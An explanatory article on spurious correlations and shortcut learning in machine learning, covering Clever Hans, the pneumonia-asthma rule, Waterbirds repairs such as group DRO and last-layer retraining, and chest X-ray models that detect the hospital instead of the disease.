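# Spurious correlations and hidden confounders in machine learning without reliable ground truth

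## Shortcuts, hidden states and the need for an answer key

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the cases where the model will be used. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut, a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Many shortcuts arise from a confounder, a variable that influences or tracks both the input and the label and so makes them appear related. For instance, most photographs of cows show grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows well in typical settings but fail when the cow is on a beach.

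When a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach, anyone who looks at the picture can spot the mistake. Many machine learning tasks offer no such check. If nobody can establish the right answer, a shortcut may pass every available test.

### Fitting by average error

A supervised learner starts from examples with answers attached. Write them as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as an image and $y_i$ is its label. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ assigns each prediction a penalty, small when the prediction matches the label and large when it does not. Training searches for the numbers that make the average penalty over all $N$ examples as low as possible. Written out, that average is

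$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f_\theta(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_N), y_N)}{N}$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, which Vapnik discussed in 1991 as a general principle of learning. "Risk" is the expected loss over the whole population of cases, and the average loss over the sample stands in for it. Developers then usually measure the model on a test set that they split off at random before training, so a model that has only memorised its training examples does badly.

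The formula has no term for why a feature goes with a label. A feature matters only as far as it lowers the loss, whether it causes the label, results from it, or shares a cause with it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A cause $X_1$ varies at random with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$. A third variable, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. For instance, $Y$ could be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ the exposure that caused it, and $X_2$ the dose of medicine that doctors gave in response.

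Let $\sigma^2$ be 10. The best prediction of $Y$ from its cause alone has an average squared error of 10. With both variables available, the best linear prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2$$

and the error falls to about 0.9. Minimising average error therefore puts ten times as much weight on the consequence as on the cause. In this population that is no mistake, since $X_2$ really is the better guide to $Y$. The trouble starts when conditions change. At $\sigma^2 = 20$ the best weights are already different, 1/21 and 20/21. If some outside intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, one of the changes that Arjovsky and colleagues allow for, the fitted rule predicts a value near 909,000 for a $Y$ that has not moved. The plain rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ does worse on the training data and stays correct on average under both changes.

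A randomly chosen test set does not reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because it comes from the same conditions as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small standard network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules correctly sort both these pictures and new ones made the same way: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network had learned to go by location, and it dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects around. Bell and Wang (2024) make the general point in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the optimisation finds.

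A model often learns the wrong rule partly because the shortcut tends to be simpler, according to Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The shortcut may also be less noisy, as $X_2$ is in the example above. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the problem, since the new data contains the same link. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes it as a problem that scaling does not easily resolve. Data from several sources can help if the sources are kept separate, because a link that varies between them can then be recognised as a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the usual practice of shuffling all the data together before splitting it discards this information.

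### Clever Hans

The best-known shortcut in the literature is that of Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. Hans seemed able to add, read and keep track of the calendar, and he answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904, a commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers investigated and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments reported in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911).

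Pfungst's main method was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present had seen it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. Large blinders had much the same effect. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in 2 of 35 when he could not.

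The cue turned out to be posture. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, then unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right number of taps. Hans tapped while the questioner leaned and stopped at the jerk. Once Pfungst understood this, he could produce any answer. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

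In an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer, so his head movement coincided with the correct number. More exhibitions of that kind, even with harder sums, would have seemed like further evidence that the horse could calculate. Pfungst was able to separate the two because he suspected that the questioner mattered and because the answers could always be checked against the card afterwards. Even then, a careless version of the test would have misled him. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, he could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted such trials as trials without sight, which made it look as though the horse needed no visual cue.

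### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital care their risk would have been much higher than average, so using this pattern to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

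One of the project's datasets, which Caruana and colleagues took up again two decades later, covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It describes each patient by 46 features, among them age, heart rate, blood tests and findings from the chest X-ray. None of the 46 is the care the patient went on to receive. That care is a hidden state, a condition that affects the data without appearing in it as a variable. (In the strict vocabulary of causal inference it is a mediator, because asthma leads to the care and the care to survival. It counts as a confounder in the looser sense above: it tracks the input, influences the label, and makes asthma look protective.)

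Testing the models on the 4,352 patients in the test set could not reveal the problem. Those patients had been treated in the same hospitals under the same admission practices, so counting asthma as protective would, if anything, have improved a model's score. People caught the error because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way, and the researchers decided against using them on patients. They could have repaired the asthma error, but they worried about similar errors they could not see. Perhaps pregnant women, too, received more aggressive treatment and would be rated low-risk. The worry looks well founded. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of model whose terms a doctor can inspect one by one, the asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and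 a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. They suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it.

### What "spurious" means

The abstract of a talk on this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, calls the correlation between asthma and survival "not necessarily right or wrong" and gives the example of an insurance company. An insurer can use the correlation as it stands to forecast deaths among patients who will get the usual care, but a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to send home. This makes it unclear whether the correlation should be called spurious.

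Researchers define spurious correlation in several ways. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, uses a purely statistical definition, in which a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ form a spurious pair if $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Taken literally, this covers every informative attribute, including causes of the label. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) uses the narrower, traditional statistical meaning, in which two variables are correlated but neither causes the other. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines spurious features as those whose relation to the label differs between training and test data. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that authors mostly leave causation aside and object to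 a correlation on one of four other grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it is harmful.

These definitions conflict in real cases. Bell and Wang point out that tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. The link is not causal, but it is stable, and moonlight would predict the tide fairly well. By contrast, asthma does lead to better survival, because it gets patients intensive care, but the link is useless for deciding who needs that care.

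From here on, "spurious" has the meaning given in the opening sentence and describes a link that holds in the collected data but not in the cases the model has to serve. This is closest to the definition used by Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. By this standard, the moonlight is a fair predictor, and the asthma pattern is spurious for the doctor but not for the insurer. The cases have to be named because, as Bell and Wang note, all correlations would be spurious if they had to hold under every conceivable distribution of data. Applying the definition also requires some knowledge of the right answers from outside the dataset.

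### Ground truth, label and proxy label

Ground truth is the fact the model is supposed to predict, and the label is what the dataset records for it. The two often match or nearly match, and practitioners use the terms interchangeably. A proxy label is a recorded substitute for the ground truth, such as a phrase in a doctor's report, a rater's choice between two answers, or a majority vote.

The pneumonia data show that a label can be accurate and still be a proxy. Nothing suggests that the hospitals misrecorded which patients died. But the decision to admit a patient depends on whether the patient would die *without* hospital care, and nobody observed that for the patients who went to intensive care. Recording deaths more carefully would not have provided this information.

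### The test oracle

Software engineers met the same difficulty before machine learning was common. To test a program, they run it on some input and check the output, which requires a test oracle, a procedure that reliably determines whether an output is correct. The difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people write them to find an answer they do not have. One fallback she describes is the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same task, so that the tester can compare the two outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, both may contain the same error.

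Liem and Panichella (2020) argue in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* that supervised learning has these problems too, even though its datasets come with answers. Developers treat the labels as the oracle, both to train the model and to evaluate it, but nothing guarantees that the labels are correct. As a test case, they ran four well-known models on the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet's 2012 challenge, a standard benchmark that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with one label per photograph. Each model's top five guesses included the official label more than 90% of the time, but for 2,269 images (4.5%), none of the four models had it in their top five.

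Some of these misses look like faults in the answer key. One photograph is labeled "bucket", but all four models predicted "baseball", the more conspicuous object, with full confidence. In another, the standard cropping removed the labeled kneepad and left a white patch. The models also confused "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate categories, 114 times. A model with a perfect score on this benchmark would have to predict "kneepad" from the white patch, which would be a reason to check how it made that prediction.

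The 2,269 images have suspect labels, and Liem and Panichella leave it to people to judge whether each label is wrong. Four models trained on the same photographs may share a shortcut, so their agreement against a label is only a reason to check it. Here a person can check by looking at the photograph, because the baseball is visible. In a task where nobody can see the right answer, the same disagreement would not show whether the models or the labels were wrong. Bad labels can even reverse the ranking of two models, as a later calculation shows.

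### A chess position and a medical scan

How vulnerable a task is to these problems depends a good deal on where the information that determines the right answer is. Here, that information is called explicit if it lies wholly within the input. A full description of a chess position is explicit in this sense. It gives the place of every piece, the side to move and the few facts about earlier moves that still matter, such as the right to castle. Together with the rules of the game, these facts determine which moves are legal and which of them win. Working that out may take an enormous amount of computing, but no other fact about the players or the room would change the answer.

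Diagnosing pneumonia depends partly on information outside the chest scan, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The scan also contains information unrelated to the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that recognised the hospital from a metal token on the scan and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The scanner's settings, or the doctor's reason for ordering the scan, may also be hidden states if no one has recorded them.

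A model can learn a shortcut even when its input contains all the information it needs. In the toy example, the picture showed the star's whole shape, but the network classified it by location. The researchers could test for this by moving the star to another corner, because they would still know it was a star. To run the same test on scans, they would first have to suspect the hidden state, then find scans in which it varied independently of the disease, and score the model's answers against a diagnosis more reliable than the labels it was trained on.

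## The Waterbirds experiment, where truth and confounder are both known

Shortcuts are easiest to study when researchers build them into the data on purpose. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually predicts the answer. They knew the species of every bird and chose the backgrounds themselves, so they had reliable labels and a record of the confounder, both of which collections of medical scans often lack.

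### Building the dataset

The birds come from an existing collection of photographs that gives the species and exact outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (gulls, pelicans, puffins and so on) and waterfowl such as mallards as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds got a forest. The 4,795 training pictures therefore fall into four very unequal groups:

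| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would get 4,555 of these pictures (95%) right, but it would get every picture in two of the four groups wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in both the test set and the validation set, which developers use to choose a model's settings. Developers normally set aside a random part of the training data for validation. A random validation set of the same size (about 1,200 pictures) would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues wanted a stable comparison between methods, and they warned that choosing settings on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

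### Average and worst-group accuracy

The Waterbirds experiment began with ordinary training, which minimises average error, on a standard image network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. The network reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test set, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and confounder it classified least accurately, was 60.0%.

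Average accuracy stays high because the groups the model struggles with are small. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of a network of the same kind on all four groups: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The last two groups make up 5% of the training data, so mistakes on them lower the model's average accuracy by only about 1.3 points.

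Checking accuracy on the training pictures would not have revealed the network's reliance on the background either. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise 56 exceptions and still use the background for new pictures.

### Three repairs

Researchers have proposed many ways to close this gap. Three of the best known are group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues; Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues; and last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call deep feature reweighting. They differ mainly in how many pictures must come with a group label, that is, a note of the background as well as the bird. On Waterbirds they score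 as follows:

| Method | Pictures that need a group label | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None required | 60.0–74.9% | 97.3–98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training set and validation set | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, to train the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

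The range for ordinary training comes from the three papers, which used different settings.

**Group DRO** changes what training tries to minimise. Let $n_g$ be the number of training pictures in group $g$. In place of the average loss over all pictures, the method takes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

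The algorithm gives each group an equal starting weight. At each step it draws a picture from one of the groups and computes the loss. It then raises that group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups on which the network keeps doing badly therefore come to have the most influence on training.

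Minimising the largest group loss did not work very well on its own. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond hair is correlated with being female. This happens because of the memorisation described above. If the network fits every training picture perfectly, the loss is close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest loss changes almost nothing.

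Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by increasing the usual penalty on large network weights ten-thousandfold, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training then fitted the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. A wider search over settings gave the 91.4% in the table.

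**Last-layer retraining** is based on the finding that a network can learn to recognise the birds quite well and still rely too much on the background when there is one. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on pictures with the usual 95% match and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any mismatched pictures got 94% on the grey backgrounds, against 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures.

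The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, so this is where the background gets its say. The repair has these steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without any group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take a small set of pictures with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and cut the other groups down to the same size at random.
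4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced pictures from the validation set and averaged the result over ten random selections. The fourth step, an ordinary logistic regression, takes very little computing.

The method can only reweight features that the network has already extracted. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, on top of a harder one, a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training example, they could no longer use the network's features to tell cars from trucks with high accuracy. The Waterbirds networks also benefited from earlier training on a large collection of photographs, though the method worked on some simpler datasets without it.

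**Just Train Twice** does without group labels in training and infers the difficult cases from a first model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues train this model only briefly, so that it picks up the easy background rule but has no time to memorise the exceptions. They collect the training pictures it gets wrong in an error set $E$, then train a second model from the start with those pictures repeated $\lambda$ times. The second model minimises

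$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The rest of the set included many landbirds on water, as hoped, but also waterbirds on water, probably because the data contains few waterbirds overall.

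The method still needs background labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose the first model's training time and the size of $\lambda$ to give the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% they got from ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. But when they tuned by worst-group accuracy on only a tenth of the validation set, 119 pictures, the method still reached 86.9%.

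### What the repairs take for granted

All three repairs therefore depend on someone having thought of the background as a possible confounder. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature use group labels, at least to choose settings, and Liu and colleagues concede that developers may find it hard to define the groups in a real application. There are also proofs that no method can, in general, recover the groups from the data alone.

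Group DRO can help even when the confounder is known only approximately. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on CelebA without gender labels, using instead a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. A developer who suspects roughly the right confounder can therefore get most of the benefit. However, lipstick is a close proxy for gender in these photographs, and choosing it required knowing that gender was the problem.

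The repairs also depend on correct bird labels, which Waterbirds has. If annotators had mistakenly recorded 2% of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, those 70 pictures would outnumber the 56 real waterbirds on land. Sorting the pictures by label and background would put all 126 in the same group, and a model that identified every bird correctly would score 44% on it. Group DRO would give this group the most weight and push the model towards calling landbirds waterbirds. The same errors in the balanced set's labels would also affect last-layer retraining.

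Just Train Twice would have a similar problem. Its first model classifies a bird in a forest as a landbird, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird ends up in the error set along with the real waterbirds in forests, because its label also disagrees with the prediction. The procedure can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label, so the second model would train on both kinds of picture $\lambda$ times.

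### When the exceptions are very few

Waterbirds is generous in another way, since its validation set contains plenty of mismatched pictures. In April 2026 a reproducibility study took this advantage away. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs, among them group DRO and last-layer retraining, on five sets of images:

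- **Squares:** artificial images in which the model should judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background also predicts the label.
- **CelebA Smiling:** faces with a watermark that is usually bolder when the person is smiling.
- **CelebA Blond:** faces in which hair colour goes with gender.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue samples, with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts.
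- **Follicles:** 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where the more mature ones also tend to be larger.

Follicles is the only dataset whose confounder and group sizes the researchers did not change. They reduced each of the others to 800 training and 200 validation images, with the confounder matching the label 98% of the time in at least one class. This left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. The test sets were much larger, so the final measurements were more reliable than any available during development.

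The repairs did much less here than on Waterbirds. In the version of Squares where both classes had a 98% match, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% before any repair, 4.8% after last-layer retraining and 50.3% after group DRO. On the corresponding version of CelebA Blond, neither method made much difference. Last-layer retraining did better on Follicles, where 93 images per group were available, and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

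These figures are somewhat unfair to the original methods. Delzer and Bender wanted every repair to start from the same biased model, so they applied group DRO after ordinary training, whereas its inventors use it from the start of training. They also retrained the last layer on images from the training set, most of which the model had already fitted perfectly, while Kirichenko and colleagues recommend images the model has not seen. The study is better evidence about the conditions than about which method is best.

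Its results on validation are more worrying because they affect any method with settings to tune. With two images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one lucky guess may decide which model a developer keeps. Delzer and Bender examined this most closely for a method that estimates how the network represents the confounder and removes that component at a chosen layer. Validation accuracy, averaged over the four groups, was consistently higher than test accuracy and sometimes led to the wrong setting. In one version of CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the confounder was removed at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On Follicles, the selected model scored 76.6% on the test set, while a nearly identical model with lower validation accuracy scored 81.1%.

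Delzer and Bender could discover this because they had kept back separate test images for which they knew both the label and the confounder. A developer with only the validation images would not have discovered any of it. The CelebA Blond test set had 20,260 images, and its smallest group had 165, compared with two in the validation set.

They also tried to obtain the group labels automatically. For each image they computed a heatmap of the features that had influenced the model's decision, then clustered similar heatmaps, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one way of deciding. This worked reliably only on Squares. On CelebA Blond the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 by a black bar that covered part of some images. These may well have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but Delzer and Bender could not evaluate them without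 ground-truth labels for the new features.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently successful repair in the study, and it needed no group labels. It alters an image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The method had the highest average over the groups in six of nine comparisons and raised worst-group accuracy on the version of Squares above to 88.3%. It replaces knowledge of the confounder with additional ground truth, because the teacher has to know the right answer. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in the experiments it was a second model that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the spurious correlation.

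### Shortcuts that nobody planted

In all but one of these datasets, the researchers deliberately planted or strengthened the shortcut. For models trained on enormous collections of images and text, nobody can list the possible confounders in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images, 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. They then used GPT-4o itself to pick out errors that may have come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

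To test them, Yang and colleagues generated twenty images for each question, ten with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present. This left 124 shortcuts, which form the benchmark SpuriVerse.

None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would have scored 40.7%. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because the questions were chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, and other models are likely to make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test. On those with the misleading feature, the best model scored 51.5%, compared with its 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

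Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original questions for the unfamiliar shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so some of what it learned carried over. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models get part of their usual performance from shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model had learned a new shortcut. The most obvious answer was typically wrong in its training images, and a tendency to avoid that answer would raise accuracy on SpuriVerse but lower it on other questions.

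For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (August 2026) automates more of the search. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". Each pattern is written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The procedure keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. An association in the data does not show that a given classifier uses the pattern, so a language model also rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops consistently, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

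Two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on the same sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. *UNMASK* confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which had not learned the patterns that BERT used to predict contradiction.

The confirmed patterns can then define the groups for last-layer retraining. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the usual confounder is the mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on this dataset using human annotations of which demographic groups were mentioned. Retraining with the automatically discovered groups reached the same accuracy without those annotations.

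*UNMASK* thus removes the need for a person to name the confounder, at least when a line of code can detect it in the text, but it still needs correct labels. Before rewriting any texts, the procedure looks at cases where a pattern appears without its usual label and checks whether the classifier predicts that label anyway. Suppose a pair of sentences contains "never" and is a contradiction, but an annotator has marked it as neutral. The procedure would count a classifier that correctly answers "contradiction" as relying on the word.

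## Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

A chest X-ray contains traces of the scanner, the technician's habits and the software that stored the file. A network can use these traces to recognise the hospital, and if one hospital has a higher proportion of sick patients than another, the network can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built the confounding backgrounds into Waterbirds, but this confounder can arise unintentionally and may not have been recorded.

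### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients.

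The researchers first checked whether a network could tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. It divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

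Zech and colleagues scored their pneumonia models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To find out how much the hospital alone was worth, they scored a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Two patients from the same hospital tie, and a tie counts as half. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other images that come from NIH, then

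$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\right] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the full collection $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.799, which gives 0.857. On the test images, Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals did better than that, with an AUC of 0.931. The table compares it with networks trained on X-rays from only one hospital.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
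|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals was no better at detecting pneumonia within either one than the network trained on that hospital alone. Its AUC on the pooled images was 0.931, probably because it had learned how common pneumonia was at each hospital. At Indiana, where that knowledge was useless, its AUC fell to 0.815. This was still the highest of the three networks' scores there, so pooling the data may not have harmed the network. But anyone who relied on the 0.931 would have overestimated its performance at a new hospital.

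To test this explanation, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
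| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on new patients from the same two hospitals. The drop at Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap, but the networks trained on the four unequal sets all scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced set.

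The risk remains even when all the data come from one hospital. Another network distinguished ward scans from emergency department scans without error in a set of 6,254 portable scans from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

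### COVID-19 detectors

The pandemic soon produced a more extreme case. Few X-rays of the new disease existed, and many developers who wanted to detect it took their positive and negative images from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. Their negatives were the 112,120 NIH images, all of which predate the disease.

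The labels were probably accurate, but the source of an image almost determined its label. Waterbirds had at least 56 waterbirds on land, but this dataset had no COVID-19 patients from NIH, so a fix that gives more weight to the exceptions would have had none to work with. Janizek similarly said in a 2021 article by the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, that the usual techniques fail when the outcome and the data source are perfectly associated.

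DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They then trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting less confounding because the positives and negatives came from the same region. It did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on its own test images and 0.70 on the American and published ones. Even in the Spanish data, the negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period.

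To find out which features the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed heatmaps of the influential pixels and trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and vice versa. Both methods picked out text markers and the edges of the image, along with some changes in the lungs that could be real signs of disease. The researchers then edited the X-rays directly. When they swapped the left and right markers between the images in one pair, the network's estimate that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even odds. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimate, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

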